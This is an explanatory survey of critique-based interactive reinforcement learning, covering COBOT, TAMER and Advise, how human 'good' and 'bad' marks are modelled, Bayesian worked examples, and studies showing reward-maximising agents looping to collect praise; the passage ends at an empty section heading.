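# Critique-based interactive learning from human feedback

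## How a person trains an agent by approving or disapproving of its actions

In critique-based interactive learning, a person trains a computer program or robot by watching it act and marking its actions as good or bad. Researchers call the learner the agent and the person the teacher (or, in some papers, the trainer). Each mark, called a critique, applies to an action the agent has just taken. Najar and Chetouani (2020) call these marks "evaluative feedback" in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*. The agent uses them to work out how the teacher wants it to behave.

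Critique-based methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Writing a score that covers everything that matters in a task is difficult, and most people cannot program one, but almost anyone can press a button for "good" or "bad".

The systems differ mainly in how they interpret a person's approval or disapproval. COBOT (2001), a chat-room agent, and TAMER (2009) treat it as a numerical reward. Advise (2013) treats it as a label that the action was right or wrong. SABL and I-SABL (2014) also learn from the absence of feedback, and COACH (2017) treats feedback as a judgment of how an action compares with the agent's current behaviour.

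### The training loop

A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates the loop that these systems share. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) tests Advise on a version with a five-by-five grid, a few walls, two food pellets and one ghost. The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. In this game, it consists of the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost, the direction the ghost faces, and which pellets remain. An action is a move available to the agent in that state.

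Suppose the last pellet is one step to the agent's left and the ghost is one step to its right. There is a dead end above the agent and a wall below it. The agent observes this state and moves, say, up. The teacher presses "good", presses "bad" or does nothing. In this literature, "silence" means that the teacher saw the action but did not mark it. The agent then updates what it has stored about moving up in this state, and the process repeats from the next state.

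The agent ultimately changes its policy, the rule that determines which action it takes, or with what probability, in each state. A beginner's policy might give each of the three moves a probability of one third. The target policy is the one the teacher wants the agent to learn, which here is to move left.

The game also has its own score, the environment reward, which is separate from the teacher's marks. In the version that Griffith and colleagues used, the agent gains 10 points for a pellet and 500 for finishing, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 for being caught. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy, here the best one. If the ghost stays where it is and later points count as much as earlier ones, the three moves compare as follows.

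| Move | What happens | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Pac-Man eats the last pellet and wins | 509 |
| Up | Pac-Man enters the dead end, comes back, then wins | 507 |
| Right | Pac-Man runs into the ghost and loses | −501 |

Going up loses 2 points and going right loses 1,010. A strict teacher would mark both moves "bad", and a mark with only two values can't show how much worse going right is.

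Pac-Man's moves affect which state comes next, so a good teacher has to look ahead. Some experiments avoid this with a contextual bandit, a task in which actions do not affect later states. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a cartoon dog to chase away rats, which appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so the teacher could judge each move by its immediate result.

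### Bayes' rule in odds form

Advise, SABL and I-SABL rest on Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 1 to 2 mean a probability of one third:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

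Suppose exactly one of the three moves in the Pac-Man state is correct and the agent has no information about which. The prior odds that "left" is correct are then 1 to 2. The agent goes left, and a teacher whose marks are right 80% of the time presses "good". A "good" has probability 0.8 if left is correct and 0.2 if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 2 to 1. The probability that left is correct rises from one third to two thirds. A second "good" raises the odds to 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%. A "bad" divides the odds by 4, cancelling one "good". If the marks were right only half the time, they would not change the odds, however many the teacher gave.

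The calculation assumes that the teacher is equally likely to mark a correct action and an incorrect one. Otherwise, receiving a mark is itself evidence about whether the action was correct. The calculation also assumes that the teacher's errors are independent, which allows the agent to multiply in a separate ratio for each mark.

### Why critique, and what the alternatives offer

Teachers can also train agents in other ways. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, such as by steering Pac-Man to the pellet, and the agent copies it. With action advice, the teacher tells the agent which move to make ("go left"). In a comparison, the teacher watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. For example, a teacher will prefer a clip of Pac-Man wandering into the dead end to one of Pac-Man meeting the ghost. The agent learns from this which behaviour is better, but not whether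 either was right.

The main argument for critique is that the teacher only has to judge how well a task is done, and many people can judge tasks they cannot do themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) cites a direct test in which the human trainers of Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, tried the task themselves and did worse than the agent. An agent that only copied their demonstrations would have struggled to outperform them. Critique is also simple to build, since two buttons are enough, whereas advice requires the designer to give every possible action its own signal.

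A mark of "good" or "bad" gives the agent less information than an instruction. If the agent moves right and the same 80%-reliable teacher presses "bad", the probability that right is the correct move falls from one third to one ninth. Left and up rise to four ninths each, and the agent still has to try one of them to find out more. The instruction "go left" would have identified the correct move in one step. Najar and Chetouani describe how teachers who can give only marks start using them to encourage actions the agent has not yet taken. An agent that treats every mark as a judgment of a past action then misinterprets them.

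Teachers may not enjoy the process either. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2018) had people train one agent by critique, using the Advise method, and another by spoken advice. Participants found the advice-taking agent less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used their input. This counts against critique, but the experiment did not isolate its effect, because the two agents also used input differently. The advice-taking agent followed advice at once and kept going in the advised direction for some time, while the other combined each approval or disapproval with what it had learned from the score. The immediate response to advice may explain some of the difference in frustration.

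### Four choices every system must make

A designer who uses critique must decide what each approval or disapproval refers to, how to interpret a lack of feedback, how to model the teacher's errors, and how to combine the feedback with environment reward if the task has any.

Because people react late, it can be unclear which action a mark refers to. The delay is typically 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 further decisions by the time a mark reached it. The cartoon dog made one move every two seconds, which removes most of the doubt. Griffith and colleagues left the problem for later work and used a simulated teacher, a program that bases its critique on a known good policy.

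The other part is the question the teacher is answering with the mark. Three teachers who want the same final behaviour can judge the move "up" in the Pac-Man state differently. A teacher answering "was that the best move?" would mark it as bad. One answering "how much was that move worth?" would praise it nearly as much as left. One answering "was that better than what you usually do?" would mark it as good if the agent has been running into the ghost, and bad if the agent already goes left.

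A teacher's silence is just as open to interpretation. Griffith and colleagues treat it as no evidence about which action is correct. Loftin and colleagues object that many dog trainers give treats but seldom punish, so a dog can infer from a withheld treat that it was wrong. People followed that pattern in just over half of the training sessions in their first two online studies, rewarding most correct moves and ignoring most incorrect ones. Other teachers respond only to mistakes, so their silence means approval. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer tends to reflect a strong opinion, because people with mild opinions don't bother to rate it. An agent also usually cannot distinguish a teacher who saw an action and stayed silent from one who wasn't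 watching.

The simplest way to handle errors is to average the marks and hope the mistakes cancel out. Griffith and colleagues instead give the agent an explicit figure for how reliable the marks are. They assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise enters between what the teacher means and what the agent receives. Loftin and colleagues assume that the error is in the teacher's judgement of the action. Both methods use a single error rate for every state and action, which is surely too simple, because a teacher is far more likely to misjudge the dead end, which loses the agent 2 points, than the ghost. Loftin and colleagues also let teachers correct slips. Their agent counts only the last mark on each action, so someone who hits the wrong key can immediately press the right one. In a system that adds up every mark, the second press would only cancel the first.

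Some systems have no environment reward, and the marks are then all the agent has to go on. Where there is a score as well, Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where the marks can enter:

- the reward itself, so that a "good" adds points to the score and, through the Q-values, also raises the worth of the moves that led up to it;
- the Q-value of the marked action, which leaves earlier moves alone;
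- the policy, where the mark changes the probability of the action directly;
- the moment of decision, where the teacher's input sways the agent's next choice and changes nothing it has stored (designers use this mostly for advice).

Learning from the score as well protects the agent against a poor teacher, because it will eventually learn from the score that the ghost is dangerous, even if the teacher's marks are wrong. But the score can also override a good teacher's feedback. Krening and Feigh point out that an agent may follow a person's instructions at first and later drift to whatever policy maximises the score, which is a failure if the person wanted the task done in a particular way.

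### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Papers on critique often call teachers inconsistent, which can mean two different things. Griffith and colleagues mean that the teacher's marks sometimes disagree with the correct policy. They define consistency, C, as the probability that a mark judges the action correctly, so a perfect teacher has C = 1 and one who marks at random has C = 0.5. In ordinary speech, an inconsistent teacher contradicts their own earlier marks, for example by approving an action and later disapproving of the same action in the same state.

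A teacher's marks can be consistent but wrong, or inconsistent but mostly right. A teacher who wrongly believes that the dead end is the best route might mark "up" as good ten times in a row. These marks never conflict, but an agent that assumes 80% reliability multiplies its odds by 4 each time and ends up about 524,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong move. Another teacher might mark "left" as good eight times and bad twice. Those marks do conflict, but the agent ends up 2,048 to 1 in favour of the right move. The agent's calculation assumes that errors are independent, so more marks help when errors are scattered but make the result worse when they come from a steady misconception.

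The two faults also differ in how easy they are to detect. Metz and colleagues distinguish precision, which is high when a teacher gives the same behaviour the same feedback each time, from bias, which is systematic error. A researcher can check precision by showing a teacher the same behaviour several times. Bias is much harder to measure without an independent standard of what is correct, and the lack of such a standard is often why people use human teachers.

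Recent evidence suggests that people may rate similar behaviour inconsistently. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings that 50 people had given on a sliding scale while watching agents learn three visual games. They used an image-recognition network to group similar stretches of behaviour and found that these had often received very different ratings, though this was less obvious in the bowling game than in the two games of search and pursuit. Ji and Chen suggest that expectations rise during training, so people reward an agent early for trying and later want results. This explanation is plausible, but the scatter in the plots could also come from random error or from details that mattered to the viewer and that the network missed.

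If a teacher's expectations shift, some contradictory feedback is deliberate. A teacher may praise "up" while the agent is still running into the ghost, then mark the same move "bad" once the agent has learned to avoid the ghost. Under Griffith and colleagues' definition, one of those marks must be an error, even though the teacher wanted the agent to go left all along.

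## Feedback treated as numerical reward: COBOT and TAMER

The simplest way to use a teacher's feedback is to count each "good" as +1 and each "bad" as −1 and have the agent maximise the total. Reinforcement learning already has well-tested algorithms for maximising a score, so a designer only has to replace the usual score with the teacher's feedback. However, people do not give approval the way a game awards points.

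### COBOT

COBOT was a chat agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world whose users talked and acted out gestures by typing. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) first reported how it learned from those users, and *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) gave a fuller account. Every few minutes COBOT chose one of nine actions, such as raising sports as a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying quiet. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. Hugging or spanking COBOT also counted as reward or punishment, but with less weight. COBOT credited feedback to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm passed some of it back to earlier actions.

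COBOT learned separate preferences for each user and combined those of the people in the room, which stopped a few enthusiasts from controlling how it behaved towards everyone.

Over five months COBOT took 63,123 actions, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 did so on 20 actions or fewer. Most users gave so little feedback that COBOT chose almost at random for them. It did learn from the few who gave more. One user gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly liked "roll calls", a word game in which people chime in to agree with a phrase, and COBOT learned to choose roll calls for that user 99% of the time.

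By the usual measure, average reward, however, COBOT got worse over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to users growing bored with things they had enjoyed when they were new, and to satisfied users no longer bothering to respond. Two of the keenest teachers gave less feedback over time even as COBOT came to match their tastes. Declining positive feedback is a problem for any system that treats feedback as reward. If the agent counts an action that receives no feedback as having zero reward, it will lower its estimate of an action that the user still likes.

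### How praise can lead an agent in circles

Tasks with a goal bring a more serious problem. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor three steps from the goal, and reaching the goal ends the task. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. Like most reinforcement learners, the agent discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a mark two steps away counts for 0.99² of its face value. It can walk straight to the goal or pace forwards and backwards forever:

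finish: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 3

pace: 1 − (0.5 × 0.99) + 0.99² − (0.5 × 0.99³) + … = (1 − 0.5 × 0.99) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25

An agent that maximises total reward will pace back and forth instead of finishing, because each lap yields a net positive reward and finishing stops further reward. This happens even though the teacher correctly marks which steps are good and which are bad.

Raising the reward at the goal helps only if the increase is very large. In this corridor, the final step would have to earn about 25 instead of 1, and without discounting, no finite reward would be enough. The teacher could also punish a step back as heavily as they reward a step forward. Or the designer could make the agent more short-sighted by lowering the discount factor below about 0.82, which makes finishing the better choice everywhere in the corridor.

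Whether this matters in practice depends on how people use praise and blame. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable robots*, had people train a simulated cook in a virtual kitchen. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that 16 of the 18 teachers gave more positive marks than negative ones in the first quarter of the session, when the cook was usually at its worst. They then checked 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment. Eight of the Tetris teachers did so even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

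Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people gave praise in anticipation. A teacher would reward an object that the cook had not yet picked up, hoping to draw the cook's attention to it. A learner that credits praise to its last action will instead become more likely to repeat that action.

Knox and Stone tested directly whether people's marks reward an agent for going round in loops. They used the records of 19 people who had taught Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. For each person, they built a model that predicted the mark that person would give to any action. A fresh agent then learned from each model for 4,000 attempts, at a range of discount factors. With no discounting, the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed under any of the 19 models. At a discount factor of 0.99, it failed in the same way under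 18 of them. The failing agents collected more predicted approval than the successful ones, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were all going round in loops.

Those 19 people had taught an agent that maximized only the next mark, so they had never seen a loop or had a chance to correct one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people taught an agent, live, to cross a small maze, with the discount factor set at 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as the factor rose. Some teachers adapted, and one teaching the 0.9 agent noticed that only the punishment key seemed to have much effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 teachers, including half of those who punished more than they rewarded, gave marks that contained at least one loop that an agent with no discounting would exploit.

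People may simply need more time to see the effect of their praise. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) examined this with a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Teachers responded to each move on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1).

In the first experiment, 39 people judged single moves by 24 different dogs. Ho and colleagues then added up what each person would have given a dog that walked most of the way along the path, turned off through the garden and returned to its starting tile. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. In the second experiment, 37 people taught one dog over eight days. Its moves were scripted so that it appeared to learn, and on the last day it walked the same loop. The average total was lower,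 at +0.67, but 24 of the 37 people still gave more reward than punishment.

People do cut back on praise once the learner is competent. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) repeated the eight-day experiment with seven perfect days before the loop. The average total reward for the loop was then indistinguishable from zero. Teachers still praised correct steps, though, so shorter loops on the path could have continued to earn a positive total.

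In the most informative experiment in the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to teach virtual dogs that learned from their feedback using one of six algorithms. Four algorithms treated feedback as reward and maximised its total, while two treated it as evidence about whether an action was correct. People taught the whole task to the agents that treated feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising agents learned to stay on the path but did not reliably go into the house, because they could collect more praise outside it. Their teachers did not reduce praise for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did.

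The reward-maximising agents were able to learn the task. Simulated teachers succeeded with all six algorithms by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing backward steps and trips into the garden. People did not teach this way. They seem to use praise to tell the learner that what it did was right, and do not expect it to seek more praise.

### TAMER

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", still uses numerical feedback but doesn't add it up over time. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, assume that a teacher who watches closely considers an action's consequences before marking it. The mark for going right in Pac-Man, for example, already reflects the ghost. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out long-run effects and can instead predict what mark each action would get.

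The agent does this in a repeating cycle:

1. For each action available in the current state, it predicts the mark the teacher would give.
2. It takes the action with the highest predicted mark.
3. If the teacher gives a mark, the agent divides the credit for it among the actions the teacher could have been reacting to.
4. It compares the mark with what it had predicted for those actions and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

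If the teacher is silent, the agent skips the last two steps and leaves the model unchanged. Knox and Stone reason that the teacher may have looked away, or may have stopped because they are happy with the result. This avoids COBOT's difficulty with fading praise, because an action keeps its predicted mark when the teacher stops rewarding it.

Dividing the credit matters when the agent acts faster than a person can respond. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that a mark referred to something that had happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. Each action's share is the probability that it was the target. Suppose a mark of +1 arrives just as an action ends:

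| When the action took place | Part of it inside the window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds ago | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds ago | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The agent blends its descriptions of the three eligible actions in these proportions and predicts a mark for the blend. If it predicts +0.4, the error is 0.6, and it adjusts the model upwards by a small fraction of that error. Some of the credit will go to actions the teacher did not mean, but over many marks the action that deserves it should receive the most. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so Knox and Stone could skip this step and give the whole mark to the latest placement.

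The agent also needs no special rule for trying new things. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the teacher keeps marking that action down until its predicted mark falls below another action's, and the agent switches. This fails if the teacher doesn't know about a better action, because the agent won't look for alternatives to an action that already earns praise.

Nine people trained Tetris agents, which were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier system that learned from the game's score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The trainers had already practised on two other agents, so their total effort was more than three games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

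The 19 Mountain Car teachers produced a similar but less dramatic result. Their agents outperformed a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five attempts, then performed about as well as it did. The weakest teachers' agents finished somewhat behind it. Teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others, which supports the claim that people need no technical training to use the method. TAMER seems to be a good way to reach decent performance quickly, but not the best possible performance.

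### What looking one step ahead costs

TAMER avoids the loops because it sets the discount factor to zero, so the agent ignores any praise it could collect later by going back and coming forward again. In the corridor, the agent compares +1 for stepping forward with −0.5 for stepping back, and steps forward. It does the same at each tile until it reaches the goal.

Other designers had already chosen low discount factors without saying why. Knox and Stone found that COBOT used 0.7 and Thomaz and Breazeal's cook used 0.75, both well below what is normal for a task's own score. Either value would be low enough to make finishing the better choice in the corridor.

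The drawback is that the teacher has to do all the planning. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) describes this as forcing the teacher to micromanage. The agent learns which step to take in each place, but not where the steps are meant to lead. If someone blocks the corridor, an agent that had learned that the goal is worth reaching could plan another route, but a TAMER agent has only its predictions about single steps. It can also discover a shortcut the teacher never thought of only by accident.

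Looking one step ahead also works only if the right action gets the highest reward, and many people do not teach that way. In the first dog experiment, Ho and colleagues found that 17 of the 39 teachers rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Such a teacher might give +1 for both a step forward and a step back. TAMER would then rate both steps equally, and the dog could wander along the path indefinitely. Misunderstanding the task, the usual explanation for such rewards, does not fit most of the 17, since 12 of them had mentioned going to the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn.

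Changes in the feedback while the agent is learning also cause a problem. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that teachers raise their standards as the agent improves, and chose a model that could keep adjusting. MacGlashan and colleagues later found that a robot trained with TAMER could unlearn what it had been taught.

Knox and Stone found one way to let the agent look further ahead. In the corridor, pacing is attractive because reaching the goal ends the praise. If the agent instead returns to the start and treats the next attempt as a continuation of the last, it can keep earning praise after reaching the goal. An agent that keeps reaching the goal earns +1 on every step, which is worth about 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 25 for pacing. With this change, people successfully taught the maze to agents with a discount factor of 0.99, and there was some evidence that the agents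 had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there.

The maze had only 30 squares, so the agent could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times between moves. In larger tasks, an agent usually has to concentrate on the squares near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit, performance dropped, apparently because the agent found nearby praise before it had calculated the values of more distant squares.

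### Combining marks with environment reward

TAMER ignores the task's own score, which wastes information when a score exists. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) had a person train a TAMER agent first, then used the resulting model of the person's marks to help an agent that was learning from the score. In *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox (2012) found that combining the marks with the score can consistently do better than using either alone. Three of the combination methods became standard baselines, and Griffith and colleagues later tested Advise against them.

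In the table, H is the predicted mark for an action, Q is the action's Q-value learned from the score, and β is a weight the designer chooses.

| Method | What the agent does | Where the marks enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from (environment reward + β × H) | The reward |
| Action biasing | Takes the action with the highest Q + β × H | The choice of action; Q stays as it was |
| Control sharing | With probability β, takes the action with the highest H; otherwise chooses by Q | The choice of action; Q stays as it was |

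Reward shaping can bring the loops back, because the marks become part of the total that the agent maximises. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 when extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state a fixed value, and the extra reward for a move is the change in that value, adjusted for discounting. Without discounting, the extra rewards on any trip that ends where it began add up to zero. In the corridor, a step back would have to lose exactly as much reward as a step forward had gained. Teachers' marks rarely balance this way, as the dog experiments show.

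Action biasing and control sharing avoid this because they do not change the learned Q-values. If the designer later sets β to zero, the teacher no longer influences the choice of action.

All three methods require the designer to set β by hand, and usually also a rate at which it shrinks so that the agent gradually comes to rely on the score instead of the feedback. The earlier Pac-Man state, where left is worth 509, up 507 and right −501, shows how much the choice of β matters. Suppose the agent has learned these values and uses action biasing, but the teacher wrongly marks up as +1 and left as −1. The agent then compares 507 + β with 509 − β, and goes up into the dead end if β is above 1. For the same mistake to make it go right, into the ghost, β would have to exceed 505.

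A β of 10 therefore looks sensible, because the teacher has complete control while the Q-values are all still zero, and later can make the agent lose 2 points but not 1,010. But if the game's designer multiplied every score by 100, the same β would no longer be enough to change the choice between left and up, even though the task and the teacher were the same. In control sharing, β is a probability, so the scale of the score doesn't matter. The size of the predicted marks doesn't matter either, so the agent follows a weak preference of the teacher as often as a strong one.

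None of these constants measures how often the teacher is wrong. A designer who doubts the teacher can lower β, but that weakens correct and incorrect marks alike, and the methods include no rule for how far to lower it. They also treat an action supported by one mark the same as an action supported by ten if the model predicts +1 for both.

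## Feedback treated as right-or-wrong labels on actions: Advise

Advise replaces the hand-set weight β with an estimate of C, the probability that a mark is correct. The agent uses C and a count of the marks to calculate how likely each action is to be the correct one. The marks therefore carry more weight when there are more of them or when the teacher is more reliable. Griffith and colleagues call this policy shaping because the agent uses critique as evidence about which action is correct, without turning it into reward.

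### From a count of marks to a probability

Suppose a teacher has marked one action in one state "good" g times and "bad" b times. (Griffith and colleagues call these marks "right" and "wrong".) If the action is correct, each "good" had probability C and each "bad" had probability 1 − C. If the action is incorrect, the two probabilities swap places. The whole set of marks then has these probabilities:

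if the action is correct: C^g × (1 − C)^b

if the action is incorrect: (1 − C)^g × C^b

The feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher gives feedback on an action. Advise assumes L is the same for correct and incorrect actions, so L cancels out when the agent estimates whether an action is correct, and the agent learns nothing when the teacher gives no feedback.

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio, (C / (1 − C))^(g − b). It depends only on g − b, the number of "good" marks minus the number of "bad" ones. This is the net label count, written Δ (delta). Griffith and colleagues assume that, before any marks, the action is as likely to be correct as incorrect. The prior odds are then 1 to 1, and the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds directly. Written as a probability, this is the first Advise formula:

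P(action is correct) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, an action with a net count of +2 has a 0.94 probability of being correct. A count of 0 gives 0.5, and a count of −1 gives 0.2.

### When only one action can be best

The first formula treats each action separately, so it allows a state to have several correct actions or none. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues instead assumed that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind. A "good" for one action is then also evidence against the others, and a "bad" makes each of the others more likely to be the best one.

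For action a to be the best one, a must be correct and every other action must be incorrect. Multiplying the evidence for each of these gives the second formula:

P(a is best) ∝ C^(Δ of a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all the other actions)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent computes the right-hand side for each action, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

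The formula has a simpler form. Dividing every action's result by (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all actions) leaves their proportions unchanged, because that number is the same for each of them. Each action is left with a weight that depends only on its own marks:

weight of a = (C / (1 − C))^(Δ of a)

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) extend Advise to several teachers in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* and write it in this shorter form.

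In the earlier Pac-Man state, left wins the game, up leads into a dead end and right leads into the ghost. Suppose C is 0.8 and the net counts are +2 for left, 0 for up and −1 for right. C / (1 − C) is 4, so the weights are 4² = 16, 4⁰ = 1 and 4⁻¹ = 0.25. Dividing each by their total, 17.25, gives probabilities of 0.928, 0.058 and 0.014. Griffith and colleagues call these probabilities the feedback policy.

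In the reviews published by the conference that accepted the paper, one anonymous reviewer thought it too strong to assume a single best action, and asked what would happen if a teacher switched between two good ones. Griffith and colleagues replied that the assumption lets the agent learn more from each mark. They said that if a teacher praises two actions, both will still become more likely than the rest, but more slowly.

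The arithmetic supports them. If left and up both had a count of +2 and right had 0, the agent would choose left 48% of the time, up 48% and right 3%. Griffith and colleagues did not test the assumption in their experiments, however. Where a state had several equally good moves, they took 10 points off the environment reward for all but one, so that only one was best.

### Combining the marks with the game's score

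The agent also needs a policy learned from the environment reward. Griffith and colleagues obtained one using Bayesian Q-learning, which Dearden, Friedman and Russell introduced in *Bayesian Q-learning*. The agent stores a probability distribution for each Q-value, rather than the single estimate used in ordinary Q-learning. The distribution starts wide and narrows as the agent gains experience of the action.

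To choose an action, the agent draws a random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest value. The probability that it picks an action therefore equals the probability, given its current evidence, that the action is the best. An action it has rarely tried still has a wide distribution and will sometimes produce the highest value, so the agent keeps exploring.

Advise requires the probability of each action, which the agent can estimate by repeating the draws many times and counting how often each action has the highest value. Suppose that, early in training, left has the highest value in 200 of 1,000 draws, up in 500 and right in 300. The agent's own policy is then 0.2 for left, 0.5 for up and 0.3 for right. The agent multiplies each probability by the feedback policy's probability for the same action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

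| Move | Net count | Feedback policy | Agent's own policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +2 | 0.928 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Up | 0 | 0.058 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Right | −1 | 0.014 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Using the score alone, the agent would go into the dead end half the time. With three marks from the teacher, it goes left 85% of the time.

Multiplying the policies also applies Bayes' rule, with the agent's own policy as the prior and the marks as new evidence. Griffith and colleagues cite an astronomy technical note, *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), for the general result. If two sources each give a probability for the same answer, the combined probability is proportional to their product divided by their shared prior. The division makes no difference when the prior is the same for every possible answer.

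The rule requires the sources to be conditionally independent. For Advise, this means that once we know which move is best, the marks should contain no further information about what the agent has experienced in the game. A simulated teacher that makes mistakes at random meets this condition, but a person watching the same games may not. If the ghost happens to turn away several times just as Pac-Man moves towards it, the move may look safe from both the score and the person's marks, and multiplication counts the same lucky streak twice.

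A reviewer objected that multiplication gives the two sources equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy already reflects its own uncertainty. If C is close to 0.5, the feedback policy gives every action almost the same probability, and multiplying by it barely changes the agent's own policy.

That answers the objection only if both policies measure their uncertainty accurately. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian Q-learning becomes confident too quickly. Advise itself has only one parameter, but to correct for this overconfidence they added an exploration setting to the full system and tuned it by hand for each game, to 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger.

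The combined policy also does not account for how much worse the other moves are. Dearden and colleagues note this drawback in choosing actions by their probability of being best, and the teacher's right-or-wrong marks don't correct it. In the table, the 13% chance of going up lowers the agent's score by about 0.3 points on average, since the dead end loses only 2 points. The 2% chance of going right lowers it by about 20 points, because meeting the ghost loses 1,010.

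Unlike the methods that use β, Advise needs no schedule for shifting control from the teacher to the score, because each source gains influence as its evidence builds up. After many games, an agent may give one move nearly all the probability, and a few marks will then hardly change its choice. If the marks keep coming and C is not exactly 0.5, they will eventually be enough on their own to identify the teacher's preferred action.

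### What the net count leaves out

Advise treats an action with fifty "good" marks and fifty "bad" ones the same as an action with no marks, since both have a net count of zero. If C is known and the teacher's errors are independent, this loses no information about whether the action is correct, because the conflicting marks cancel out.

Evenly split marks still give some information about the teacher. If C were 0.8, a correct action with 100 marks should have about 80 "good" ones, and an incorrect action about 20. Either action would have about a 1 in 60 billion chance of an exact 50–50 split. Such a split suggests that C is wrong, that the teacher has changed their mind, or that the state description leaves out something the teacher can see. Advise cannot detect any of these. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez,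 2021) uses the separate totals of "good" and "bad" marks to estimate C during training.

The net count also ignores the order of the marks. If a teacher marks a move "good" ten times and then decides it was a mistake, the next ten "bad" marks only bring the count back to zero.

Another reviewer argued that Advise does turn feedback into a value, because it reduces the marks to a number. Griffith and colleagues accepted that Δ is a value in the sense that it determines how likely the agent is to take an action. But they said that Δ does not estimate future reward and that the learning algorithm never mixes it with the Q-values.

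Treating feedback as labels on actions prevents the loops that trap agents that take praise as reward. In the corridor example, suppose the teacher gives one "good" for stepping towards the goal and one "bad" for stepping back. At C = 0.8, the weights are 4 and 0.25, so on the teacher's evidence alone the agent steps forward with odds of 16 to 1. Pacing back and forth brings no reward, and if the teacher keeps marking the steps the same way, it only adds evidence for going forward.

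Each net count applies to a single action in a single state, so an agent praised for going left in one position learns nothing about a similar position one square away. This works on a small board, where the same states recur. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle will almost never return to exactly the same state, so most of its counts would stay at zero.

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network on the teacher's right-or-wrong labels so that it could generalise to similar states. The network uses the version of Advise that allows several correct actions. They tested it with a simulated teacher on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. Because tuning the settings would take too much human feedback, they averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen settings. When every label was correct, the system clearly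 outperformed the same learner without feedback. When 75% or 60% of the labels were correct, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Tests in Pac-Man and Frogger

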